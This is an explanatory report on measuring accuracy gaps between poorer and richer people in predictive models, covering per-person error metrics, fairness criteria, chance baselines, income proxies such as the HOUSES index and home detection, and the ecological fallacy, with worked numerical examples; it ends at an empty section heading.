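# When predictive models are less accurate for poorer people: how the gap is measured and what it means

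## What it means for a model to be less accurate for poorer people

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something nobody has observed yet. Banks use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, health insurance regulators use them to estimate what a patient's care will cost, and urban researchers use them to describe how people move around. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy across everyone in a test. That average can be high even when the model makes much larger errors for people with low incomes or little education.

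In this report, a "prediction" can be about the past as well as the future. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses the word both for whether a loan applicant will repay and for whether a financial fraud has already happened. In both cases the model estimates a fact that is not yet known, and people can check the estimate once they learn the fact.

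### Errors and averages

When a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, its accuracy is the share of people it gets right. When it predicts a quantity, such as a year's medical spending, its error is how far the prediction is from the true value, in dollars or as a percentage. Per-user error is this error for one person. An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy, or in average error, between two groups of people.

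Suppose a model has 100 users. For 90 of them its error is 10%, and for the other 10 it is 40%. The average error is

(90 × 10% + 10 × 40%) / 100 = 13%.

The average error of 13% is close to the 10% error of the 90 users and far from the 40% error of the other 10, because each group counts in proportion to its size. The smaller group's higher error raises the average by only 3 points, which is the group's share of the users (a tenth) times the accuracy gap (30 points). Suppose the developers change the model so that the error of the 90 falls to 8% while that of the 10 rises to 50%. The average error improves to 12.2%, even though the accuracy gap grows from 30 points to 42.

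A model's average error also depends on the group sizes in the test data. Suppose the error rate is 40% for the badly served group and 10% for everyone else. If the badly served group makes up a tenth of the test data but half of the population, the average error is 13% in the test and 25% in the population. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which a system has an accuracy of 90% because it is right about all 90 people in one group, although it is wrong about all 10 in another.

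Real systems show spreads nearly as wide. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, tested five algorithms of the kind that recommends films from other people's ratings. They measured how often an algorithm put a pair of items in the same order as the user did, so guessing would score 50%. On one set of film ratings, an algorithm called EASE averaged 61.3%, but it scored 82.3% for the best-served 1% of users and 43%, worse than guessing, for the worst-served 1%. Some of that spread is luck, since sorting people by their results always produces a top and a bottom. Luck does not explain all of it, because users whose tastes resembled other people's tended to get better recommendations on this dataset and the two others tested. Analytis and Hager did not look at income, so their result shows how much accuracy can vary around an average,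 but not whether it is lower for poorer users.

### Splitting the average by social position

Testing whether a model is less accurate for poorer people requires a definition of "poorer". Socioeconomic status is a person's position in society by income, wealth, education or occupation. These usually go together, but not always. A graduate student, for example, can be poor and highly educated. Researchers therefore often try several measures. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compares American college students by family income (below or above $91,800), by whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend college, and by how disadvantaged their high school was.

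Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The practice is older than machine learning. Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported by race, gender and age. They also warn against reading too much into a first result. Groups differ in many ways at once, so an apparent effect of group membership may come from something else, such as poorer lighting in one group's photographs. For this reason, they regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory.

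### Three things people call bias

Newspapers and researchers often call a model "biased" when it treats groups differently. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) rightly call the word overloaded in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. People use it for at least three different complaints.

One meaning is that the model's errors are larger for a group. This accuracy gap concerns only the size of the errors, so the model's predictions may be too high for some members of the group and too low for others.

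Lower accuracy can also mean that the model systematically overpredicts or underpredicts for the group. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, studied the formulas that American health insurance markets use to pay insurers more for sicker customers. In their example, people with mental health and substance use disorders cost $10,000 a year on average, but the formula predicts $8,000. An insurer then loses an average of $2,000 on each of these customers, which gives it a reason to design plans that put them off. The usual measure of fit, computed across all customers, does not reveal this underprediction. The $2,000 average also does not show how far off the formula is for any one person, since large errors in both directions can cancel.

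Errors can also lean without any difference in their size. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, examined models that estimate the wealth of African localities from satellite images. The models overestimated wealth in poorer places and underestimated it in richer ones. The cause lies in ordinary training, which rewards a small average error: when an image is ambiguous, the safest estimate is one near the values that are common in the data. Pettersson and colleagues approximate the effect by a straight line,

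prediction = k × true value + m, with k below 1.

As an illustration, suppose k = 0.8 and m = 10, so that the model predicts 0.8 times a place's true wealth plus 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. A poor place with a true value of 20 gets a prediction of 26, and a rich place with a true value of 80 gets 74. Both errors are 6 points, so a comparison of error sizes would find no accuracy gap. But an aid agency using the map would think the poor place is better off than it is.

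Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, conclude that ignoring the direction of errors will rarely make sense, because overpredicting and underpredicting usually have different consequences. This is right for predictions about money and medical care, but less obviously right for film recommendations or descriptions of someone's daily movements, where neither direction is clearly worse and the size of the error is the natural thing to compare.

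The remaining complaint is that a group receives fewer favourable decisions, such as loan approvals or college admissions. This can happen without any error. The long argument over the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests, comes partly from confusing this complaint with the previous one. Critics often call the tests biased because average scores differ between groups. Friedman and colleagues instead examined whether the scores underpredict how well disadvantaged students will do. At several highly selective colleges, they found that students with the same score earned similar first-year grades whatever their background. Students from less advantaged high schools did, if anything, slightly worse than their scores implied, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores therefore did not underpredict these students' grades. The study covers only admitted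 students, and because it compares averages, it does not show whether poorer students' grades scatter more widely around the prediction, which would be an accuracy gap.

### An invented lender

A small example shows how the three complaints differ. A lender's model gives each applicant a score, meant to be the probability that he or she would repay, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The scores are right on average in every group, so nine in ten of the people in each group who score 0.9 would repay. The table compares 100 richer applicants with 100 poorer ones. The last column shows the result for the same 100 poorer applicants if their files held less information relevant to repayment, so that the model could only weakly separate those who would repay from those who would not.

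| | Richer applicants | Poorer applicants | The same poorer applicants with thinner files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80 at 0.9, 20 at 0.1 | 40 at 0.9, 60 at 0.1 | 40 at 0.6, 60 at 0.3 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Would repay | 74 | 42 | 42 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 72 of 74 (97%) | 36 of 42 (86%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
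| Approved, of those who would not | 8 of 26 (31%) | 4 of 58 (7%) | 16 of 58 (28%) |

When poorer and richer applicants have equally good files, poorer applicants get half as many loans, but the model is equally accurate for both groups and its scores are neither too high nor too low on average for either. When poorer applicants have thinner files, the model is 24 percentage points less accurate for them. Its scores are still right on average, and poorer applicants still get 40 loans. But the number of poorer applicants who are refused even though they would have repaid rises from 6 to 18, which approval counts alone don't show.

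A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels."

### The standard fairness criteria

Computer scientists have turned these complaints into formal conditions, four of which recur in the literature on unequal accuracy. *Calibration* by group holds when, in each group, the score matches the share of people with that score who have the outcome, so that 70% of those who score 0.7 repay. *Equalized odds* holds when the groups have the same true positive rate (the share approved among those who would repay) and the same false positive rate (the share approved among those who would not). *Demographic parity* holds when each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate, regardless of outcomes. *Equal accuracy* holds when the model predicts correctly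 for the same share of people in each group.

Calibration is a property of groups of people with the same score, so it can't establish with certainty what any one of them will do. A calibrated model can also be very inaccurate. In the lender's table, the scores are calibrated in all three columns, including the one where the model gets 34 people in 100 wrong. Across the first two columns, the model satisfies calibration and equal accuracy but not equalized odds or demographic parity.

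Something similar happened with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool's overall error rates were roughly the same for black and white defendants, but the errors ran in opposite directions. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be wrongly labelled high-risk, while white defendants were more often wrongly labelled low-risk. The developers replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, and computer scientists soon proved that when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds.

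A model will nearly always fail some fairness criterion, and which failure matters depends on the use. Zink and Rose, for instance, reject demographic parity for the insurance formulas because the underpaid groups often do cost more, and equal predictions would be unfair to everyone. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform unequally when the groups differ in their circumstances. An accuracy gap is therefore a reason to check the model for faults, but it does not prove that the model has any.

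### Bad fit and bad forecasts

Studies that report larger errors for poorer people measure different kinds of error. Some measure how well a model fits past behaviour. The researcher adjusts the model to a person's records and then measures how far its description is from those same records. Using this approach, Napoli, Karsai and Moro (2024) found in *One rule does not fit all* that a general rule of human movement describes lower-income phone users less well. Other studies measure how well a model forecasts by comparing its output with what happens later. Gursoy and Kakadiaris did this with projections of COVID-19 in US counties and found that forecast errors differed by race.

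Testing on held-out data falls between the two. The researcher builds the model without some of the records, then tests it on those records. Analytis and Hager built their algorithms on 60% of each user's ratings, used another 20% to adjust the settings, and tested on the last 20%. The test ratings were new to the algorithms but not necessarily later than the others. Zink and Rose combined the two safeguards by predicting people's 2016 spending from their 2015 diagnoses and testing each formula on people whose data had not been used to build it.

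How well a model fits past records can differ from how well it forecasts. Someone who goes from home to a factory and back six days a week may break a general rule about how often people try new places, yet a model that simply repeats last week's movements would forecast that person very well. Conversely, a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce every record it was built on and fail on the next one, because it was fitted to accidents as well as habits. Evidence that a model fits poorer people worse is therefore evidence that it describes their lives less well. A separate test is needed to find out whether it would also mislead a planner about what they will do next month.

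## How error is measured for a single person

To compare errors between groups, a researcher first has to measure the error for each person, and there are several ways to do this. Suppose one household spends 100 a week and a model predicts 80, while another spends 1,000 and the model predicts 900. The error is larger for the poorer household by some standard measures and larger for the richer one by others.

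### Amounts

Absolute error is the size of the miss, whatever its direction:

absolute error = |actual − predicted|.

For the poorer household this is |100 − 80| = 20, and for the richer one |1,000 − 900| = 100. Percentage error divides the miss by the actual value:

percentage error = 100 × |actual − predicted| / actual.

The poorer household now has an error of 100 × 20 / 100 = 20%, and the richer one has an error of 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The accuracy gap has reversed, although the model and the data are the same.

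Absolute error and percentage error are both correct measures, and which one matters depends on what the prediction is for. A supermarket chain that orders stock should look at absolute error, because it loses money on every unit it gets wrong. Percentage error is more informative for someone who helps families budget, because a family living on 100 a week will probably struggle more to cover an unexpected expense of 20 than a family living on 1,000 will to cover one of 100. Absolute error in money also tends to make predictions for richer people look worse simply because the amounts are larger.

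A person usually has many records, and the researcher averages the errors over them. Many researchers square the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that average absolute error is lowest for a model that predicts the person's median, and average squared error is lowest for one that predicts the mean. The median and mean are far apart for people whose behaviour is irregular. If someone spends nothing on six days of the week and 70 on the seventh, a model that predicts 0 every day has an average absolute error of 10, while a model that predicts the daily average of 10 has an average absolute error of about 17. The model that predicts 0 has the lower absolute error even though it misses all of this person's spending, but its average squared error is higher (700 against 600).

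Percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero, and it only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. If the temperature is 20°C and the forecast was 22°C, the error is 10%, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit is off by about 5%. Percentage error also tends to favour models that predict too low, because a prediction that is too low can never be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount.

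Forecasters devised the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) to fix some of this. It divides by the sum of the actual and predicted values, then averages over the person's records:

symmetric percentage error = |actual − predicted| / (|actual| + |predicted|).

The score is 20 / 180 = 0.11 for the poorer household and 100 / 1,900 = 0.05 for the richer one. This version of the score ranges from 0 to 1, but some authors multiply it by 2 or by 200, so published scores aren't always comparable.

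The measure is symmetric in that swapping the actual and predicted values does not change it. But for a given actual value, it penalizes low predictions more than high ones that are off by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a prediction of 50 scores 0.33 and a prediction of 150 scores 0.20. Kolassa (2026) adds in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that when the actual value is zero, every prediction gets the maximum error score, however close it is, and concludes that nobody should use the measure.

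That seems right for quantities that are often zero, such as daily purchases, but it is too strong for waiting times. Napoli and colleagues use the measure for the number of steps a phone user takes before visiting somewhere new, which is always at least one. If the model predicts a wait of 10, actual waits of 5 and 20 both score 0.33, and it is sensible to give the same score to a wait half as long as predicted and one twice as long.

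Another approach is to divide a person's error by how hard that person is to predict. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors, which use the naive forecast as the yardstick. The naive forecast just repeats the last known value, so its average error is the average change from one week to the next:

scaled error = |actual − predicted| / average week-to-week change.

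Suppose the poorer household's spending usually changes by 25 from week to week and the richer household's by 80. The scaled errors are 20 / 25 = 0.8 and 100 / 80 = 1.25. A score above 1 means that the model did worse than repeating last week's figure usually does. The gap has reversed again:

| | Household spending 100 | Household spending 1,000 | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 20 | 100 | Richer |
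| Percentage error | 20% | 10% | Poorer |
| Symmetric percentage error | 0.11 | 0.05 | Poorer |
| Scaled error | 0.8 | 1.25 | Richer |

Scaled error is suitable for judging whether a model is useful for a particular person, but less so for judging who bears the consequences of its errors. A family with erratic income may have a low scaled error even though the model's predictions are off by a large amount every week.

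### Shares and survey answers

Some models predict how a person divides visits, time or money among several options. The usual measure of error is then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed shares q and the predicted shares p:

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose a person makes 60% of their visits to one place, 30% to another and 10% to a third, while the model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is

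0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040.

It is zero when the shares match exactly, and infinite if the person goes somewhere the model gave a predicted share of zero. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends it for comparing probability distributions but notes that it is not a true distance, because the value between two distributions can be larger than the sum of the values going through a third. It also depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping the observed and predicted shares in the example gives 0.047.

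The divergence, D, measures how much evidence each visit provides, on average, against the model. If a person chose places at random with the model's probabilities, the chance of ending up with the observed shares after n visits would shrink roughly like e^(−nD). With D = 0.040, that is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, after 100 visits and e⁻⁴⁰, or practically zero, after 1,000.

This makes KL divergence a good choice for testing whether a model describes someone's habits, but a poor one for planning bus routes, because it ignores geography. It penalizes a model as much for predicting the clinic next door to the right one as for predicting a clinic across town.

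Survey researchers face a different problem, since answers have a fixed range. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models that receive a person's earlier survey answers and then respond to new questions in that person's place. They scored each twin by

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Dividing the error by the scale's range, here 6, makes questions with different scales comparable, but the resulting score makes weak predictions look good. Peng and colleagues found that random answers score 0.629.

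The score from random guessing also differs between people. On a seven-point scale, a random guess is off by an average of 1.7 points for someone who answered 4, for an accuracy of 0.71, and by an average of 3 points for someone who answered 7, for an accuracy of 0.50. So if one group picks the middle of the scale more often than another, random guessing alone will produce an accuracy gap between them.

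### Lists of likely places

Many models produce a ranked list, for instance of the places a person is most likely to visit next. Top-k accuracy checks whether the truth appears among the first k entries:

top-k accuracy = 1 if an actual choice is among the k highest-ranked options, and 0 otherwise.

*Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this to audit a model that predicts the movements of 4.9 million phone users in Texas. The model was counted as correct for a user if at least one place they visited in the following week was among its top 20 predictions. If someone visits five places and the best-ranked of them is 17th on the list, their top-20 accuracy is 1 and their top-10 accuracy is 0.

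With this rule, a person who visits more places has more chances of a hit. Suppose each visit has a probability h of being on the list, independently of the others. The probability of at least one hit in m visits is

1 − (1 − h)^m.

If each visit has a probability h = 0.1 of being on the list, and a person counts as a success when at least one of their visits is on it, a person who makes 3 visits in the week has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of counting as a success. A person who makes 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance, even though the list is equally good for both. If poorer people go to fewer shops and restaurants, this measure could show an accuracy gap of up to 61 percentage points that comes only from the number of visits.

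In practice, people who visit few places may also be easier to predict. *Returners and explorers dichotomy in human mobility* (Pappalardo, Simini and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes "returners", who limit much of their movement to a few locations, from "explorers", who do not. A returner who goes only to a factory and a supermarket gives the model just two chances, but if each is 90% likely to succeed, at least one hit is almost certain. Top-k accuracy mixes the number of chances with how likely each is to succeed. That is fine for an advertiser who can show someone 20 offers and needs only one to appeal. For comparing people, a fairer score is the share of a person's visits that are on the list, which is 10% for both people in the example with h = 0.1.

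### The chance baseline

Most human behaviour is partly unpredictable, so even a model that is exactly right about a person will make errors. The chance baseline is the amount of error such a model would make because of randomness alone. A raw error score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Shopping trips are a simple case. Suppose a person's trips occur at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and the model predicts exactly that average. The number of trips in a month then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the average:

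| Average trips a month | Average absolute error | Error as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 74% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 25 | 4.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8% |

The model is perfect for everyone in this table, but comparing the person making 4 trips with the person making 25 would still show a large accuracy gap. Which of them the model appears to predict better depends on the measure.

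Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, call this mistake the "naïve scaling trap". They work on forecasts of supermarket sales, where managers routinely conclude that a model fails for slow-selling products. They argue that an error of 70% can be excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, while an error of 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. To avoid the trap, they group predictions of similar size and compare the error in each group with what an ideal forecast would achieve. The same method works for people. A researcher can compare poorer and richer shoppers for whom the model predicts about the same number of trips, instead of comparing all poorer shoppers with all richer ones.

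The Poisson distribution is only a benchmark, and real behaviour can be more or less regular. Tichy and colleagues report that customers of the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's bought about 87.5% of items singly and the rest two or more at a time. This bunching makes sales harder to predict than the benchmark implies, while fixed routines make people easier to predict.

When no simple formula gives the baseline, researchers can find it by simulation. They use the model, with the settings that fit a particular person, to generate many artificial histories, and calculate the error for each one just as they did for the real person. If the real error is well outside the range of the simulated errors, chance is not a good explanation for it.

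In the Exploration and Preferential Return (EPR) model, a person at each step either tries a new place, with a certain probability, or returns to a familiar one. Napoli and colleagues used this model to give each phone user an artificial counterpart with the same tendency to explore. A simplified version shows why matching that tendency matters. If the probability of trying a new place is always 1 in 5, the expected wait for a new place is 5 steps, but actual waits range from 1 to more than 20. The average symmetric percentage error is then about 0.34, even though the model is exactly right. If the probability is 1 in 2, waits are shorter and more alike, and the average error is 0.24.

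In Napoli and colleagues' simulations, error also falls as a simulated person explores more. So a person who rarely goes anywhere new will have a worse raw score than someone who explores often, even if the model describes both of them perfectly. If poorer people explore less, part of any gap in raw scores comes from chance rather than from differences in how well the model fits.

An error far below the baseline is also a sign that the model is wrong. Someone who tries a new restaurant on exactly every fifth outing would have an error of 0 instead of 0.34. The model predicts this person's average wait perfectly but wrongly treats their choices as random. The chance baseline is therefore different from irreducible error, which is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the given inputs. The irreducible error here is zero, because a better model could use the pattern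 to predict every new restaurant visit.

### People with few records

A person's error score is an average over their records, so it is noisy when there are few of them. In the example with a 1 in 5 chance of exploring, if the model is right, the error will usually fall between 0.30 and 0.38 for a person with 100 recorded waits and between about 0.25 and 0.43 for a person with 25. An error of 0.42 would therefore be strong evidence against the model if the person had 100 waits, but it would be within the usual range if they had 25.

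The number of records per user can vary widely within a dataset. Kumar and colleagues' Texas users had an average of 67 visits each, with a range of 1 to 2,625. If a researcher ranks such users by error, those with few records will cluster at both ends of the ranking, because their scores vary the most. Top-k accuracy over a single week is an extreme case, because each user scores either 0 or 1. It gives very little information about any one user and is useful mainly as an average over many.

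Ordinary noise at least tends to cancel out when researchers average over thousands of people. KL divergence has a worse problem, because it can't be negative. Random fluctuations in a person's observed shares can only push it above zero, so a small number of records inflates the score as well as making it noisier. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, gives the size of the effect. For a person who follows the model exactly, with n independent visits spread over k places, 2n times the divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is k − 1. The expected divergence is therefore approximately

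(k − 1) / (2n).

Even when the model is exactly right, the divergence expected from chance is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 for a person with 11 places and 500 visits. With 50 visits, it rises to 10 / 100 = 0.10. The earlier example had three places and a divergence of 0.040, the amount expected from chance alone after 25 visits.

Averaging over more people does not remove this inflation. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) show in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* that when there are many places and many more visits than places, the divergence can cluster tightly around its inflated average. If one group's records are consistently shorter, its average score will be consistently worse. Real visits are also not independent, since people often go to the same place several times in a row. Fifty such visits contain less information than fifty independent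 ones, so the true inflation is probably larger than the formula implies.

The simplest remedy is to simulate each person with their own number of records, so that the baseline contains the same inflation as the real score. Napoli and colleagues do this when they simulate visit frequencies. Their regressions are less thorough, because they control for the number of places but not the number of visits, and the inflation depends on both. Another option is to draw the same number of records from everyone before calculating the scores, which discards data but makes the scores comparable. Researchers also often drop people with very few records. This makes the remaining scores more reliable, but if poorer people tend to have fewer records, it removes many of the people the comparison is meant to study.

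## How a person's socioeconomic status is determined

To find out whether a model is less accurate for poorer people, a researcher has to know who is poor, but most large datasets do not include income. Phone location data record where a device was and when, but not who was carrying it (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*). Social media companies also collect little demographic information. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, note that Facebook requires a gender and a birth date to open an account, while LinkedIn requires neither.

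Researchers use substitutes for income. Substitutes that describe a person closely tend to be available for few people, while those that cover millions mostly describe the area where a person lives.

### Asking people

The most direct method is to ask people in a survey. In household travel surveys, for example, people report their trips along with their income, age and household size. Uğurel and colleagues used surveys from the Seattle region, the latest of which covered 5,959 people in 2023. Respondents gave their income in brackets, and 59% of those with a recorded income were in the top one, which started at $100,000. A researcher could use these data to compare people below $25,000 with everyone else, but not to find out whether a model's accuracy keeps rising with income within the top bracket.

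Surveys are also small compared with the datasets that companies use to build models. Researchers can survey a platform's users and, with their permission, link their answers to their accounts, but Wang and Singh consider this far too expensive for studies of millions of users, especially since few people respond. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse.

Some surveys ask about education or occupation instead of income. People usually know their qualifications, and may be more willing to disclose them than their income. But education is a poor guide to the income of, say, a successful builder who left school at 16. Older people are also less likely to have degrees, so a comparison by education is partly a comparison by age. Occupation is hard to use for retired or unemployed people, and it doesn't reflect what the rest of the household earns.

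Researchers can also infer income from behaviour. Uğurel and colleagues describe the relationships between travel and personal characteristics as often weak, noisy and dependent on context, so a model that is accurate in one city may be inaccurate in another. Wang and Singh inferred only gender, partly because it can be inferred very accurately.

Guessing socioeconomic status from behaviour is especially risky when measuring an accuracy gap. Suppose a program labels people as poor because they visit few places, and a mobility model does badly for people who visit few places. The model will then look less accurate for the "poor", whatever they earn. *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling* (2021) has a milder version of this problem. It ranks phone users by airtime spending and finds that the top fifth produce about half of all recorded trips and the bottom fifth less than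 5%. But the phone company only records people's locations when they use their phones, so people who spend more on airtime will tend to have more recorded trips even if they don't travel more.

### Housing records

Health researchers often have something that mobility researchers lack, which is the patient's address. The HOUSES index (short for Housing-Based Socioeconomic Status) uses the address to look up four features of the home in the records of the county assessor, the official who values property for tax. Researchers calculate how many standard deviations the home is above or below the average for each feature, which is its z-score, and add the results:

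HOUSES = z(bedrooms) + z(bathrooms) + z(floor area) + z(building value).

A higher HOUSES score means higher status, and researchers usually treat the lowest quarter as the low-status group. According to *Socioeconomic Inequities in Preemptive Kidney Transplantation and Graft Survival*, the scores are standardized within each county, and studies have linked them to 62 outcomes in about 1.5 million patients. The index leaves out home ownership because adding it made no significant difference to the results. *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* reports that HOUSES is available in all 50 US states.

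HOUSES describes a building rather than the people in it. Two families who share a large house get a high score, and so does a widow who can no longer afford to heat hers. Someone with no fixed address gets no score. Scores are standardized within counties, so the same house can score low in a rich county and high in a poor one. This makes the index better for comparing neighbours than for comparing people across the country.

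The index's developers explain in *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* that they wanted to avoid neighbourhood statistics, which misclassify many individuals. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a study of dementia prediction in Minnesota. Their neighbourhood measure was the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks small census areas by disadvantage, either nationally or within one state.

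In one cohort of 3,041 participants, HOUSES classified 652 as low-status. The national version of the deprivation index also classified 78 of these (12%) as low-status, and the state version 261 (40%). The 12% overstates the disagreement, because the national index classified only 129 participants as low-status in total and so could have matched at most a fifth of the 652. Of those 129, 60% were also low-status by HOUSES, compared with 21% of all participants. Living in a deprived neighbourhood was thus a fairly good sign of poor housing, but most people in poor housing lived in other neighbourhoods.

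The choice of measure also changed the accuracy gap. Liu and colleagues averaged the rates of missed cases and false alarms for each group. For one of their models, this average was higher for low-status people by 2.4 percentage points when they measured status with HOUSES, 2.5 with the national index and 8.4 with the state index. These figures are uncertain because some of the groups were small. For a larger cohort of 19,572 people, they had to use the neighbourhood index because HOUSES was not available.

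### Finding a home from a phone

Mobility researchers usually can't look up where a phone's owner lives, because data companies and researchers remove exact home coordinates to protect privacy. Instead, they estimate the owner's neighbourhood and use its census figures in place of the owner's own. A neighbourhood statistic used this way is called an area-based proxy.

Napoli and colleagues tested a general rule of human movement on American phone users. They took each user's home to be the census block group where the phone was most often found between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A block group is a small area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. They dropped users who had spent fewer than 10 nights in their inferred home area, and assigned each remaining user the median household income of their block group. They used the block group's share of graduates as a measure of education. The lower-income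 people in the study are therefore people who live in lower-income neighbourhoods.

This method can put people in the wrong neighbourhood. Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* that night-time rules can fail for night-shift workers, people with more than one residence and people whose phones report only occasionally. Someone who cleans offices at night might be assigned the income of the business district. Such a mistake is much more serious than a small error in location. At its best, the method Recalde and colleagues propose was off by an average of 22 metres, which would usually leave a person in the right census area.

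In *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025) tested a method that infers where people live from where their phones are at night. They compared its results with known homes in two datasets. In one, users had reported where they lived. In the other, which covered five middle-income countries in 2020, experts had identified the homes from movement records and satellite images. The lenient setting counted a place as home only if the phone spent at least half of its recorded night hours there, and the strict setting required 90%.

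| | Self-reported homes | Homes identified by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: correct, when a home was found | 93% | 72% |
| Lenient: no home found | 4% | 10% |
| Strict: correct, when a home was found | 97% | 88% |
| Strict: no home found | 39% | 40% |

The strict setting is more accurate partly because it drops about two in five users, those with irregular nights or patchy data. If poorer people are more likely to work nights or have patchy data, the setting will drop a larger share of them. De Sojo and colleagues compared accuracy by age, gender, type of settlement and national income, but not by users' own income, so their results do not show whether poorer people's homes are harder to find.

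*Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* (2024) found that even well-established algorithms can infer significantly different home locations from the same kind of data. If errors in locating homes are unrelated to how well the mobility model works, they will tend to make an accuracy gap look smaller, because they put some richer people in the poorer group and some poorer people in the richer one.

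### How neighbourhood averages shrink a gap

Even if every home location is correct, most neighbourhoods contain both rich and poor people, so a pattern among neighbourhoods may not hold among the individuals who live in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) traces awareness of this problem to a 1950 paper by Robinson.

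An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two areas are the same size, and 70% of residents are poor in one and 30% in the other. A model has an accuracy of 0.30 for every poor person and 0.40 for every rich person, wherever they live, so the true accuracy gap is 0.10.

A researcher who doesn't know who is poor sees only the average accuracy in each area:

poorer area: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.33

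richer area: 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.37.

A common next step is to weight these averages by census shares. Since 70% of all poor people live in the poorer area and 30% in the richer one, the estimates are

poor: 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.342

rich: 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.358.

The estimated gap is 0.016, less than a sixth of the true gap. Averaging within each area shrinks the gap by mixing rich and poor people, and the weighting shrinks it again by mixing the area averages.

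*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the weighted estimate can stay wrong however large the dataset is. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out the direction of the error. The weighted estimate is too small when members of the better-off group do better than their own neighbours in the other group, and too large when they do worse. Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 17 million American mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. When race was estimated from the census area alone, the weighted method understated the racial gaps in loan approval.

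An alternative is to draw a straight line through the area averages and extend it to an imaginary area where everyone is poor and another where nobody is. In the example, accuracy falls by 0.04 when the share of poor residents rises by 0.4, so it would fall by 0.10 if the share rose from 0 to 1. This method, called ecological regression, gets the right answer here. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) show in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the two estimates always have a fixed relationship:

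weighted gap = γ × regression gap,

where γ is the variance of the areas' poor shares divided by the variance of individual status (1 for poor, 0 for rich). In the example, the shares are each 0.2 from their average of 0.5, so their variance is 0.04. The variance of individual status is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and γ is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. If rich and poor people lived in completely separate areas, γ would be 1 and the two methods would agree. If every area had the same mix, γ would be 0 and the areas would reveal nothing about the gap.

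### When neighbourhood averages exaggerate a gap

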